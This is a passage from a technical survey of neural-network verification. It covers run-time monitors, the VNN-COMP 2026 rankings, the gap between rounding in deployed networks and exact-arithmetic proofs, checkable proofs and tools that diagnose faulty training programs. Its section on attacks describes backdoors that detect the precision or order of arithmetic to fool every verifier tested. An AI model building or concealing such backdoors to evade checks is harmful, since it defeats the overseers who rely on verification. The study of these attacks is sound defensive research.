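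The monitor's measurements need the most care. The monitor can get the distance from satellite positioning and an airport map, which do not depend on the neural network that processes the camera images. If it uses that network's distance estimate instead, a missed sign disables both the monitor and the learned component.

### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs

When there is no independent measurement, engineers can try to detect inputs that differ from the training data. A simple monitor rejects an image if the network's own confidence is low. This can fail badly because ReLU networks are piecewise linear, and their scores often keep growing linearly far from the training data. Suppose a network's score for "runway" exceeds its score for "grass" by 2x, where x is some feature of the image. Its confidence in "runway" is then usually calculated as 1/(1 + e⁻²ˣ). At x = 1, within the training data,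 this gives 88%. At x = 10, far outside the training data, it gives more than 99.9999%, so the monitor accepts the image.

Other monitors measure how far an image, or the values it produces in the network's inner neurons, is from the training examples. But the network can still give a wrong answer on an input similar to those examples. For example, one of the near collisions that Bak and Tran found was at an angle of 180 degrees, an ordinary input for ACAS Xu.

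False alarms are another problem. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a monitor that wrongly rejects 1% of normal images raises about 360 false alarms an hour. If one image in 10,000 is unfamiliar, fewer than 1% of the alarms are real, even if the monitor catches every such image. Waiting for several alarms in a row removes many of the false ones, but it delays the handover, and an aircraft at full taxiing speed covers 15 metres in a second.

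It is also hard to show that such a monitor works. Engineers can test it on snow, smoke or a dirty lens, but only because they have already thought of these conditions. Suppose the network fails once in 1,000 cases and the monitor should catch 99% of those failures, which would leave one uncaught failure in 100,000 cases. To show that the monitor catches 99%, engineers need to see it catch about 300 failures without missing any. Collecting 300 natural failures takes about 300,000 cases, as many as the 3/n rule requires for testing the whole system directly. The monitor therefore does not reduce the amount of testing unless a proof can replace the trials, as it does for the backup brake.

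### Where a backup is possible

Run-time assurance suits functions for which engineers can measure danger without the learned component and respond to it in a simple way. For example, it suits steering a taxiing aircraft if the monitor has a source for the aircraft's position other than the learned component. It does not suit pedestrian detection, because a simple, verified program that could recognise a missed pedestrian would make the network unnecessary.

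Some functions also lack a safe response. An aircraft in flight, for example, cannot stop. ACAS Xu could fall back on its original lookup table, but the networks were meant to replace that table. Stopping is not always harmless even for cars. Many Waymo cars froze during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 and blocked major intersections, according to Zipper. Pulling over can be worse, as in 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi rolled 20 feet to the kerb with a pedestrian trapped underneath.

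A language-model agent such as Codex can have a backup for some actions. The surrounding code can block every command that would change files outside one folder, whatever text the model produces, and respond safely by doing nothing and asking the user. However, that code has no simple way to check whether the program the agent writes inside the folder is correct.

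## Competitions and attacks that test the verifiers

Verifiers are large programs and can have bugs. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but when a verifier reports that it has proved a specification, users usually have to trust the program. Researchers therefore test verifiers, mainly at VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* describes the latest round, which ranked 13 tools. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) ranked seven tools under the same scoring rules the year before, in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

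### Rules and file formats

Each problem in the competition, called an instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Related instances form a benchmark, which normally has a total time limit of six hours. Each team chooses one of three equally priced Amazon cloud machines and sets its tool's parameters. The organisers then run all the tools.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and nothing for an inconclusive result, and it loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises a tool's score only if more than 15 out of 16 guesses are right. The organisers rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100 and no tool gets less than zero.

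For most instances, the organisers do not know the right answer. If two tools disagree, the one that reported a violation must provide a valid counterexample. A false proof is therefore penalised only if another tool finds a counterexample.

The networks come in ONNX, a standard file format for trained models, and the specifications in a format called VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no well-defined syntax, so each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different files. It also could not express many useful properties, so benchmark designers built workarounds into the networks. One benchmark tests whether the output of an aircraft-taxiing controller stays close to a linear formula of the aircraft's position and heading. Version 1.0 did not allow conditions that involve both inputs and outputs, so the designers added connections that copy the inputs to the output.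 Another workaround, in a benchmark on power grids, was to make the sines and cosines of the grid equations part of the network.

VNN-LIB 2.0, announced on the mailing list vnn-list in December 2025, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers. It can express nonlinear conditions and properties that involve several networks or several runs of one network. One new benchmark uses it to test whether the ACAS Xu networks are monotonic, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50 of its properties. Support for the new format is still incomplete. Four of the six benchmarks in the competition's extended track exist only in version 2.0, and only six tools scored any points in that track.

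### Results

The main ranking comes from the regular track, which has 3,373 instances across 24 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances, and a newcomer, vibecheck, solved 3,108.

| Place | Tool | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers | Benchmarks with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 | SoundnessBench |
| 2 | vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 | – |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 | – |
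| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 94 | safeNLP (86), SoundnessBench (8) |
| 5 | NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 0 | – |
| 6 | CORA | 878 | 898 | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| 7 | Bright | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 | – |
| 8 | n2v | 632 | 1,045 | 0 | – |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| 10 | ACT | 799 | 759 | 10 | Distribution shift (7), ACAS Xu (3) |
| 11 | nnenum | 683 | 695 | 58 | safeNLP (54), three others (4) |
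| 12 | SobolBox | 204 | 355 | 2 | Image generation |
| 13 | Agate | 254 | 0 | 955 | 17 benchmarks, mostly safeNLP (661) |

Verifiers have become much faster on the ACAS Xu benchmark. Reluplex needed about 110 hours to prove one property for 41 of the benchmark's networks. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Opus 4.8. It combines most of the known techniques, including bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets and mixed-integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver for GPUs. It is remarkable that code written by an AI agent came so close to a verifier with years of development behind it, and without giving any wrong answers. A newcomer to the field might not have managed this, because Bak has developed verifiers for years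 and is one of the competition's organisers.

A last-minute bug in the code that prepares counterexamples for submission caused all 955 of Agate's wrong answers by making the counterexamples invalid, so these errors are little evidence of flaws in Agate's proofs. Most of the other errors are harder to explain because the published totals combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. ACT made ten errors even though it compares its bounds with sample runs of the network to detect this kind of problem.

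NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 instances in safeNLP, a benchmark of small networks that classify sentences, but the penalties for its 86 wrong answers reduced its score on that benchmark to zero. Penalties also reduced its score on SoundnessBench to zero. Without them, NeuralSAT would have come third in the overall ranking.

### What the scores hide

SobolBox reports properties as "proved" without proving them. It runs the network on many sample inputs, searches near the most promising ones for more extreme outputs, and reports "proved" if the outputs it has seen leave no room for a violation. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound", but the competition counted 204 of them as correct proofs. On the aircraft-taxiing benchmark, SobolBox got full marks alongside eight other tools, although 59 of its 60 answers there were unsound results of this kind. NNV and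 n2v can also use conformal prediction, which provides only a probabilistic guarantee. A correct answer earns the same 10 points whichever method produced it.

This makes it impossible to confirm one of the most surprising results, in which ACT reported proofs of all 200 specifications for two small vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. The benchmark's designers had removed images for which they could find a counterexample, so other tools had little chance of exposing a false proof. ACT proved only 35 specifications on the CIFAR-100 image classifiers, where α,β-CROWN proved 127, and it gave wrong answers on two other benchmarks, so its perfect score on the transformers is suspect.

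The ranking also depends partly on who proposes the benchmarks. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and participants propose many of the benchmarks themselves. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24, one of them with outside collaborators. On one of the seven, which concerns the stability of a drone's controller, α,β-CROWN and vibecheck solved all 80 instances, and no other tool solved more than nine. This is not necessarily unfair, since any team can propose benchmarks.

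Counting instances distorts the results in a different way, because almost a third of them belong to safeNLP, whose networks have only 128 hidden neurons. Both leading tools solved every safeNLP instance. Without safeNLP, α,β-CROWN's success rate drops from 94% to 91%, and NeuralSAT's from 78% to 73%.

At least 15 of the benchmarks date from 2024 or earlier, so the teams have had time to tune their tools to them. NNV's developers, for example, choose a different approach for each benchmark. An engineer with a new network would have to do this tuning alone. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, gives a rough idea of how a verifier performs without tuning. It searches for counterexamples, then tries bound propagation without case splitting, and it ran without a GPU. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. This suggests that counterexamples are often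 easy to find, while proofs depend much more on sophisticated methods, hardware and tuning.

Here too, network size is a poor guide to how hard a specification is to prove. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 specifications for VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, but fewer than two thirds of those for the vision transformers, which have under 80,000. Some of the VGG-16 specifications allow only a single pixel to change. The MetaRoom benchmark concerns a camera that moves through a room, but its specifications cover only movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre and rotations of around a four-thousandth of a degree. A robot's camera will usually move much further than that between two frames.

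### What still times out

Konstantin Kaulen designed the Challenging Certified Training benchmark to show where verifiers still fail. It uses six image classifiers produced by certified training, which should make them comparatively easy to verify. Kaulen first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of these 60,000 attempts, 2,994 timed out, using nearly 35 days of computing time in total.

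Timeouts can make it impossible to tell which of two networks is more robust. One classifier of small colour photographs was correct and provably robust on 66.0% of the test images, and the verifier timed out on another 6.6%. For a wider version of the same network, the figures were 60.3% and 14.3%. The true share of images on which the network is correct and robust could be as high as 72.6% for the narrow network and 74.6% for the wide one, so the wide network may be more robust despite its lower certified score.

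For the competition, Kaulen selected 60 instances of varying difficulty, including 18 that had timed out. With a time limit averaging six minutes, α,β-CROWN solved 38, vibecheck 33 and NeuralSAT 20. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples, as many as the two leaders, but produced no proofs. The photographs measure 32 by 32 or 64 by 64 pixels, and the permitted changes are at most 8/255 of a pixel's range, so these are not large problems by the standards of a real camera system.

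### Why the running network differs from the verified one

Even a verifier without bugs can prove something that is false of the running network, because most verifiers assume exact arithmetic. Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The 64-bit format keeps 53 binary digits. Just above 2⁵³ it can represent only even numbers, so a computer that adds 1 to 2⁵³ rounds the result back to 2⁵³. Working from left to right, it therefore gets

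2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1

The 32-bit format has the same problem at 2²⁴. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic.

A neuron often adds hundreds of products. A GPU splits this sum into parts and computes them in parallel, so the order of the additions depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of images the GPU processes at once. The order may also change from one run to the next.

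*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A theoretically sound verifier correctly bounds the network's output in exact arithmetic, while a practically sound one correctly bounds every output the deployed network can produce. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls the difference between the exact-arithmetic network and the deployed one the implementation gap.

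Careful rounding inside the verifier does not solve this problem. Some verifiers always round lower limits down and upper limits up, so the exact result must lie between them. If such a verifier computes 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, no step needs rounding and both limits are exactly 1. But if the deployed network computes 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, it rounds 2⁵³ + 1 to 2⁵³ and gets 0, which is outside the limits. Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic can fail in this way whenever the deployed network may use any order of addition. They also show that more elaborate methods based on linear bounds and zonotopes have the same problem.

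Many developers do not try to make their tools round carefully, and competitions give them little reason to. PyRAT's developers promise floating-point soundness only on CPUs. For the competition, they chose a machine without a GPU in 2025 but one with a GPU in 2026.

### Attacks on verifiers

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit rounding errors without modifying the network. They attacked MIPVerify, a verifier that uses mixed-integer programming, on ordinary image classifiers trained to be robust. They adjusted the brightness of an image until MIPVerify could only just prove the classification robust. The worst permitted change to such an image brings the network so close to a different answer that a tiny rounding error can change the result. They then found permitted changes that made the running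 network misclassify the image, although MIPVerify had ruled them out as counterexamples.

The rounding errors differed between five ways of computing the same network in the software library PyTorch, so each needed its own search. Jia and Rinard found that if an attacker can also choose the weights, CROWN can give wrong results too. This could happen when a company buys a network from a supplier and uses a verifier to decide whether to accept it.

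Zombori and colleagues (2021) built networks with a backdoor for this second situation. Their attack exploits rounding errors in the verifier's optimisation software rather than in the deployed network. When Szász and colleagues tried it on newer tools, it misled three that rely on optimisation, including MIPVerify, but not those that rely on bound propagation, such as β-CROWN.

Szász and colleagues designed backdoors that misled all the verifiers they tested. They added a few neurons to a classifier of handwritten digits. These neurons detect the precision or the order of the arithmetic and change the network's answers in some environments. The network with a precision backdoor classified 98.11% of the test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at the other. With one of the order backdoors, the network's accuracy was also either 98.11% or 0.11% on the same GPU and software, depending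 on whether the GPU processed images ten at a time or one at a time.

Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers, one of them in three configurations. All the verifiers detected the easiest of three order backdoors, and four detected the second. None detected the hardest order backdoor or the precision backdoor. Szász and colleagues attribute the detections of the second backdoor to luck, since the methods don't guarantee them.

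These results are a serious problem for anyone who wants to verify a network from an untrusted source. They are less alarming for a company that trains its own network, because the backdoors need carefully chosen weights that ordinary training is very unlikely to produce. The hardest order backdoor did not activate in any of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried. It shows that a verifier does not cover every possible order, but not that a real machine would use the order that triggers the backdoor.

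### How much rounding matters in ordinary networks

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) measured the risk for networks without a backdoor. The study examines a simple kind of verifier that calculates how quickly a network's scores can change as its input changes. Suppose "stop sign" leads every other label by 2 points, and this lead can shrink by at most 5 points per unit of distance from the original input. At a distance of 0.3, the lead is still at least 0.5, so the answer is robust within that distance.

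This calculation usually overestimates how quickly the lead shrinks, so the resulting safety margin could absorb rounding errors. Murray tested this on an existing verifier that uses exact arithmetic and whose code has been formally proved correct. The verifier still issued false certificates for three ordinary image classifiers that run in 32-bit arithmetic, but only for changes of size between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the sizes researchers normally use, from 0.141 to 0.3, Murray's search found no false certificate for any test image.

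Murray then gave a digit classifier large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic but leave large rounding errors. Its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The verifier certified 9,549 test images for perturbations of the normal size, 0.3, and the search found counterexamples for 24 of them. On a similarly altered classifier of colour photographs, 7.9% of the certificates were false. The verifier could not distinguish the altered networks from the originals because they are almost the same in exact arithmetic.

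Murray's solution is to calculate how far rounding can move the output and to require that much extra lead. Such a calculation can cover every order of addition. A textbook bound for the rounding error of a sum is roughly

(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|)

where n is the number of terms and u is the largest relative error of one addition, which is 2⁻⁵³ in the 64-bit format. For 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ this gives about 4. The exact sum is 1, so every order must give a result between about −3 and 5, which includes both 0 and 1. The price of this certainty is a range far wider than the results that actually occur.

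For whole networks, the drop in the share of certified images depends heavily on the task and the number format. In 32-bit arithmetic, the share fell only from 95.7% to 95.5% on handwritten digits, but from 46.1% to 18.9% on colour photographs. Measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment raised the share for photographs to 33.0%. In 64-bit arithmetic there was no loss. In 16-bit arithmetic the method certified nothing, which is a serious limitation because 16-bit arithmetic is common in large models, including the Anthropic system that sometimes dropped the most probable word.

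Murray compared the method with ERAN, the only other publicly available verifier that accounts for rounding in networks of this size. ERAN's 32-bit mode verified at most 0.02% of the images for four of the five networks. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, CORA, NNV and nnenum all assume exact arithmetic, so their competition results apply to idealised networks with no rounding error.

Another option is to verify the program that runs the network instead of a mathematical description of it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) studies this approach, which uses general software verification tools that can model floating-point operations. Murray reports that these tools solved few of the problems in the paper's benchmark, although its largest network has only 170,000 weights.

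### Tests with known answers

Some benchmarks now have answers that their designers know in advance. SAT ReLU converts 100 logic puzzles into networks, using a method similar to the one in the proof that verification is NP-complete. Half of the puzzles have a solution. Four tools answered all 100 correctly, while SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers and CORA gave one.

The α,β-CROWN team deliberately hid counterexamples in SoundnessBench that the usual search methods are unlikely to find. A tool that declares a specification proved because it cannot find a counterexample is likely to fail on this benchmark. The team's own verifier, α,β-CROWN, found 45 counterexamples but gave one wrong answer. vibecheck found 39 counterexamples, and PyRAT found only seven.

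Such benchmarks are good at exposing bugs, and would be better if the competition scored tools against the known answers, which the organisers are considering for future rounds. For now, a tool that misses a hidden counterexample loses points only if another tool finds it. More fundamentally, passing 60 or 100 tests does not establish that a verifier is sound on another network. The benchmarks also do not test whether a verifier covers all the orders and precisions that a deployed network might use.

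### Stricter checks of counterexamples

Until 2025, the competition allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that slightly violated the conditions on the input, so two contradictory answers could both be counted as correct. For example, the output of the two-neuron network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) never exceeds 2 if both inputs lie between −1 and 1. But with a tolerance of 0.0001, the competition would accept x₁ = 1.0001 and x₂ = 0, which give an output of 2.0002. One tool could prove that y never exceeds 2, another could submit this counterexample, and both would get points.

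Since 2026, a counterexample's input has had to meet its conditions exactly. The organisers calculate the output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime on a CPU. If this output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the counterexample to penalise another tool's proof.

This makes the scoring fairer and the results reproducible, but the organisers acknowledge that it does not define a valid counterexample in a way that holds for every implementation. An input on which the network fails in ONNX Runtime may be harmless on an aircraft's computer, and vice versa. To find out whether a counterexample is real, an engineer has to run it on the hardware and software that will go into the product.

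### Proofs that a second program can check

*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls it "close to infeasible" to verify a mature verifier, which is a complex library that runs on several platforms. Instead, the verifier can output a proof detailed enough for a much simpler program to check.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes what such a proof contains. It records how the verifier split the problem into cases, and gives a list of numbers for each case that shows why it contains no counterexample. Take the two-neuron network again, with the specification that y never exceeds 2.5. If both neurons are active, then y = 2x₁. A counterexample would have to satisfy

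2x₁ − 2.5 ≥ 0 and 1 − x₁ ≥ 0

Adding the first condition to twice the second gives −0.5 ≥ 0, which is impossible, so the verifier only has to record the multipliers 1 and 2 for this case. The Farkas lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution. The checker only repeats the addition and confirms that the cases together cover every possibility, so it does not depend on how the verifier found the multipliers.

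Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote a checker for proofs from the verifier Marabou. They wrote it in Imandra, a system in which one can also prove properties of the checker itself. Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025), in *PICID*, combined Marabou with a standard logic solver to produce proofs in a format that an existing, independent checker can read. PICID produced valid proofs in the vast majority of cases. Only a few verifiers produce proofs, and most of those use their own formats.

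One obstacle is the size of the proof, which grows with the number of cases. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that storing the proof can take a lot of memory even for small networks. This could quickly become a burden for tools like β-CROWN, which are fast because they examine so many cases.

Checkable proofs are the strongest remedy for bugs in verifiers. If the checker uses exact arithmetic, they also remove the verifier's own rounding errors. If the competition required such proofs, SobolBox could not earn points for its guesses, and ACT would have to substantiate its 200 results on vision transformers. It would also matter much less whether a person or an AI agent had written the verifier. The organisers call such proofs a longer-term goal. However, the proofs normally concern the network in exact arithmetic, so a valid proof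 would not have exposed the backdoors of Szász and colleagues.

### Making the arithmetic predictable

Developers can close the remaining gap by fixing the precision, the rounding rule and the order of every operation the network runs. Interval bounds that follow the same order are then practically sound. However, fixing the order removes some of the freedom that makes GPUs fast, and the proof no longer applies if a software library update changes the order.

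Fixed-point arithmetic removes the dependence on order by representing every number as a whole number of small units, such as thousandths. Adding whole numbers gives the same result in any order, as long as the total fits into memory. For example, in 64-bit whole-number arithmetic, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 1 in any order. Multiplication still requires rounding, but the error has a known limit that the verifier can include in its bounds. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible route to practical soundness, and Jia and Rinard recommend quantised networks, which use numbers with only a few possible values.

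This is the most convincing answer to attacks that exploit the order of addition, but it requires verifiers that handle such networks well. The only evidence from VNN-COMP 2026 is discouraging. It comes from a benchmark of three traffic-sign classifiers in which most or all of the weights are −1 or 1. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 specifications, and no tool proved any of the other nine.

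## Experiments on diagnosing faulty training programs and models

A counterexample shows that a network is wrong but not why. The cause may be a mistake in the training program, which is easy to miss because the program often finishes without an error message but produces a bad network. Researchers have built tools that look for these mistakes automatically and have tested the tools mostly on short programs from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask each other for help.

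### One fault, from symptom to fix

Wardat, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *DeepDiagnosis*, describe a program from that site whose developer could not work out why its results were so poor. The network sorts inputs into two classes. Its last layer has a single neuron, which passes its sum z through softmax. Softmax turns a layer's sums into probabilities by dividing eᶻ for each neuron by the total for all neurons in the layer. With only one neuron, the result is always

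eᶻ / eᶻ = 1

so the network gives the same answer for every input.

Training cannot correct this. Each step adjusts the weights using the gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. No weight in this network affects the output, so every gradient is zero and the weights keep their initial values.

The tool DeepDiagnosis monitors weights, gradients and neuron outputs during training and checks them for eight symptoms. For example, it flags a layer as dead if more than 70% of its ReLU neurons output zero, and gradients as vanished if their average size is below 10⁻⁷. In the softmax program, it reported a numerical error, which can mean zero, infinite or undefined values, in the weight changes of layer 7, just before the softmax. A decision tree with 24 rules then uses the symptom, the stage of training and the layer to choose one of seven kinds of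 change. Here it suggested changing the activation function, the function applied to the neurons' sums, in layer 8. This is the right layer to change, and its activation function should be the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which also lies between 0 and 1 but depends on z.

DeepDiagnosis took 35 seconds. An earlier tool, DeepLocalize, reported the same error after 2 seconds but suggested no fix. UMLAUT, which applies ten rules of thumb to the data, the network's structure and the training settings, detected no errors. AutoTrainer combines diagnosis with repair. It checks for five symptoms and, when it detects one, tries a list of standard remedies, continuing the training with each to see whether the problem disappears. Here, it reported that the ReLU neurons had died, tried several remedies for that, and stopped after eight minutes without fixing the problem.

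### Checking the structure and learning from injected faults

Neuralint checks a training program without running it. It turns the program into a graph and applies 23 rules, for example that the layers fit together and that successive fully connected layers get smaller. This takes seconds, but some rules describe good practice, and a program can break them and still work.

DeepFD diagnoses faults using classifiers trained on examples rather than hand-written rules. Its developers injected faults, such as a wrong loss function, into working training programs and recorded 20 features of each training run, including the loss and accuracy over time. They then trained the classifiers to recognise five types of fault from these features. *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Jahan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach with a tool called DEFault. The researchers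 collected 60 programs from Stack Overflow, repaired them, and generated 14,652 variants, of which 9,855 were faulty. DEFault covers seven categories of fault, including errors in the choice of layers.

Some of these tools did very well in their developers' own tests. According to *Fault Localization in Deep Learning-based Software* (2024), AutoTrainer repaired 309 of the 316 faults it identified in its original evaluation. But when Wardat and colleagues ran it on 53 other faulty programs, it repaired only 16.

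Detecting that something is wrong is also much easier than identifying the fault. *DeepFD* (2022) reports that UMLAUT raised an alarm for 50 of 52 faulty programs but diagnosed only 14 correctly, while DeepFD diagnosed 52% of the programs. Since all 52 programs were faulty, a tool that always raised an alarm would have had a perfect detection score.

### An independent comparison

Kim and colleagues compared four of these tools with the language model GPT-4 on 22 faulty programs. They produced each of 13 programs by injecting a single fault into a working program. The other nine contain real faults from Stack Overflow and come from DeepFD's benchmark of 58 programs. Kim and colleagues discarded the rest of that benchmark because either the program did not match its source or they could not reproduce its fault. GPT-4 received the program's text and usually a short description of the task,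 but no data from the training run.

The main measure is recall, the share of a program's known faults that a tool lists. The known faults are the settings that the original fix changed. But other changes may work just as well, so Kim and colleagues searched for alternatives. Starting from the faulty program, they changed one setting at a time, trained each variant ten times, and continued from the five best. They searched for up to 48 hours per program and found an average of 69 alternative fixes for each injected fault and 28 for each real one. They then compared each tool's answer with whichever fix it matched best.

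| Tool | All faults, original fix | All faults, any known fix | Real faults, original fix | Real faults, any known fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Neuralint | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| UMLAUT | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

GPT-4's recall of 0.91 therefore includes the alternative fixes and the injected faults, all of which it found. For a developer with a real fault, 0.62 to 0.79 is a more relevant estimate. GPT-4 also gave six or seven answers per program, and fewer than half of the fault types it named were in the best-matching fix. That is tolerable when checking a suggestion takes a few minutes of training, but less so when it takes weeks.

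The specialised tools did even worse than the table shows, because Kim and colleagues removed one common piece of advice before scoring. UMLAUT advised changing the last layer's activation function to softmax in 20 of the 22 programs, and DeepDiagnosis did so in 15, although most of these programs already used softmax there.

DeepFD may have come second largely because it reports many types of fault at once. It can report only five types, and on the injected faults it reported three of them on average. Nine of the 13 injected faults belong to those five types, and DeepFD found four of the nine. Picking the same number of types at random would have found more than five on average.

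Counting alternative fixes is reasonable, but it can reward bad advice. One of the nine real faults appears to be the softmax program described above. This time DeepDiagnosis reported the learning rate, the number that scales each weight change, as the problem. Adjusting it cannot help when every weight change is zero. The suggestion still received half credit because it matched one of two settings changed by an alternative fix.

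GPT-4 did worst on a regression program with a wrong learning rate. It named the learning rate in only one of ten attempts, perhaps because the right value depends on data that isn't in the code. In another attempt, it repeated the same suggestions until it had listed 191.

### Repair without diagnosis

Kim and colleagues also tested whether tools could repair 30 faulty programs, including all 22 from the diagnosis experiment. They scored each tool on how much of the lost performance it recovered, with 1 meaning as much as the original fix. The baseline was random search, which tries random settings and keeps the best. Random search and AutoTrainer each had the time it takes to train the faulty program 20 times.

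AutoTrainer's median score was 0.18, compared with 0.55 for random search. Random search did better on nine of the 15 programs for which AutoTrainer produced a result within the time limit. AutoTrainer's repairs lowered the accuracy of three versions of a program that classifies news articles. AutoTrainer did better on some programs, and its repairs change far fewer settings, but there is otherwise little reason to use a specialised repair tool that does worse overall than random search.

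The more sophisticated search methods HEBO and BOHB also did no better than random search, scoring 0.55 and 0.45. All three searches failed completely on a classifier of small colour photographs, which has 27 settings to choose from.

GPT-4 had a median of 1.0 and significantly improved 28 of the 30 programs. But the individual results suggest that it was not diagnosing the faults. The news classifier appears in seven versions, each with a different injected fault and an accuracy between 28% and 67%. GPT-4 raised all seven to 81%, just below the working program's 82%. It seems to have recommended settings that suit this kind of task, whatever the fault was. In an earlier trial, Kim and colleagues pointed out the faulty settings in the prompt, which made little difference.

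That may be enough for a developer who only wants a working network, but an engineer who has to explain a failure learns little from it. Random search is even less informative, because its successful repairs changed 80% to 90% of the settings.

Searching for better settings could not repair one faulty program, a classifier for handwritten digits that was right only 10% of the time, no better than guessing. The accepted answer on Stack Overflow pointed out a probable typing error: the program rescaled the training labels instead of the test images. Correcting this raised the accuracy to 95%. In the repair experiment, no tool raised it above 13%, because none could change how the program prepares its data. In the diagnosis experiment, GPT-4 did name data preparation as a fault.

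### How realistic the faults are

The benchmark's version of that digit classifier also differs from the original. *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks* (Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues, 2024) found that its official fix includes a new batch size and new activation functions in the last two layers, which the accepted answer never mentioned. One of the new functions is unsuitable for the task. GPT-4's recall on this program was only 0.40, partly because it did not suggest these unnecessary changes.

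Jahangirova and colleagues, who also ran the comparison with GPT-4, examined 305 faults from five benchmarks. They checked whether the faulty code, the fix and the training data matched the source, and whether the data were realistic. Only 47 faults, or 15%, met all four conditions. Of the 36 faults they examined from DeepFD's benchmark, which supplied the nine real faults, only two met all four. The softmax program does not meet them because its data consist of 10,000 rows of 128 ones and 10,000 rows of 128 zeros. A network that cannot tell those rows apart is broken, but we learn little about debugging a camera system by finding out why.

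Part of the problem is that Stack Overflow posts often leave out the data or part of the code, so whoever builds a benchmark from them has to invent the rest. Four of the five benchmarks also come from researchers who were evaluating their own tool or analysis, so they may have filled the gaps in ways that favored it, even unintentionally.

Injected faults avoid these problems because the researcher knows exactly what changed and can inject them into larger networks. But they are often simpler than real faults. DeepCrime, the tool that produced Kim and colleagues' injected faults, makes one change at a time, while 38% of the benchmark faults involve several. For example, Jahan and colleagues describe a program meant to classify car crashes in photographs as minor, moderate or severe. It has the wrong number of neurons in the last layer, the wrong activation function and the wrong loss function,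 and its accuracy is 32%, about the same as guessing. A developer who corrects only one of these faults may see no improvement and conclude that the correction was wrong.

Even with repeated use, DeepCrime could recreate only 20% of the 305 faults. That figure is somewhat unfair, since two of the benchmarks consist almost entirely of faults or programs that DeepCrime does not support. Without those two benchmarks, the figure is 43%.

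Jahan and colleagues compared how well tools diagnose injected and real faults. DEFault identified the right category for 92% of injected faults but only 63% of real ones, and DeepFD fell from 76% to 52%. Both tools learned from injected faults, but UMLAUT, which uses hand-written rules, dropped by about as much, from 52% to 27%. Real faults therefore seem to be inherently harder to diagnose, even though a tool had to name only one of a program's faults to get credit. A tool may do worse on developers' own programs than its score on injected faults suggests.

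### Answers a language model may have seen

The real faults in these benchmarks come from public web pages that also contain the answers. A language model trained on those pages might reproduce a memorized answer instead of diagnosing the fault. *A study on Prompt Design, Advantages and Limitations of ChatGPT* (2023) raised this risk for an earlier test on DeepFD's benchmark.

Kim and colleagues answer that the injected faults cannot have been in GPT-4's training data. This is only a partial defence, because the data may well have included the working versions, or programs much like them, and GPT-4 could have detected the differences. However, GPT-4 did better on the injected faults than on the real ones, which is the opposite of what one would expect if it had mostly been reproducing answers from Stack Overflow. Memorisation may have helped, but it probably does not explain GPT-4's whole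 lead over the other tools.

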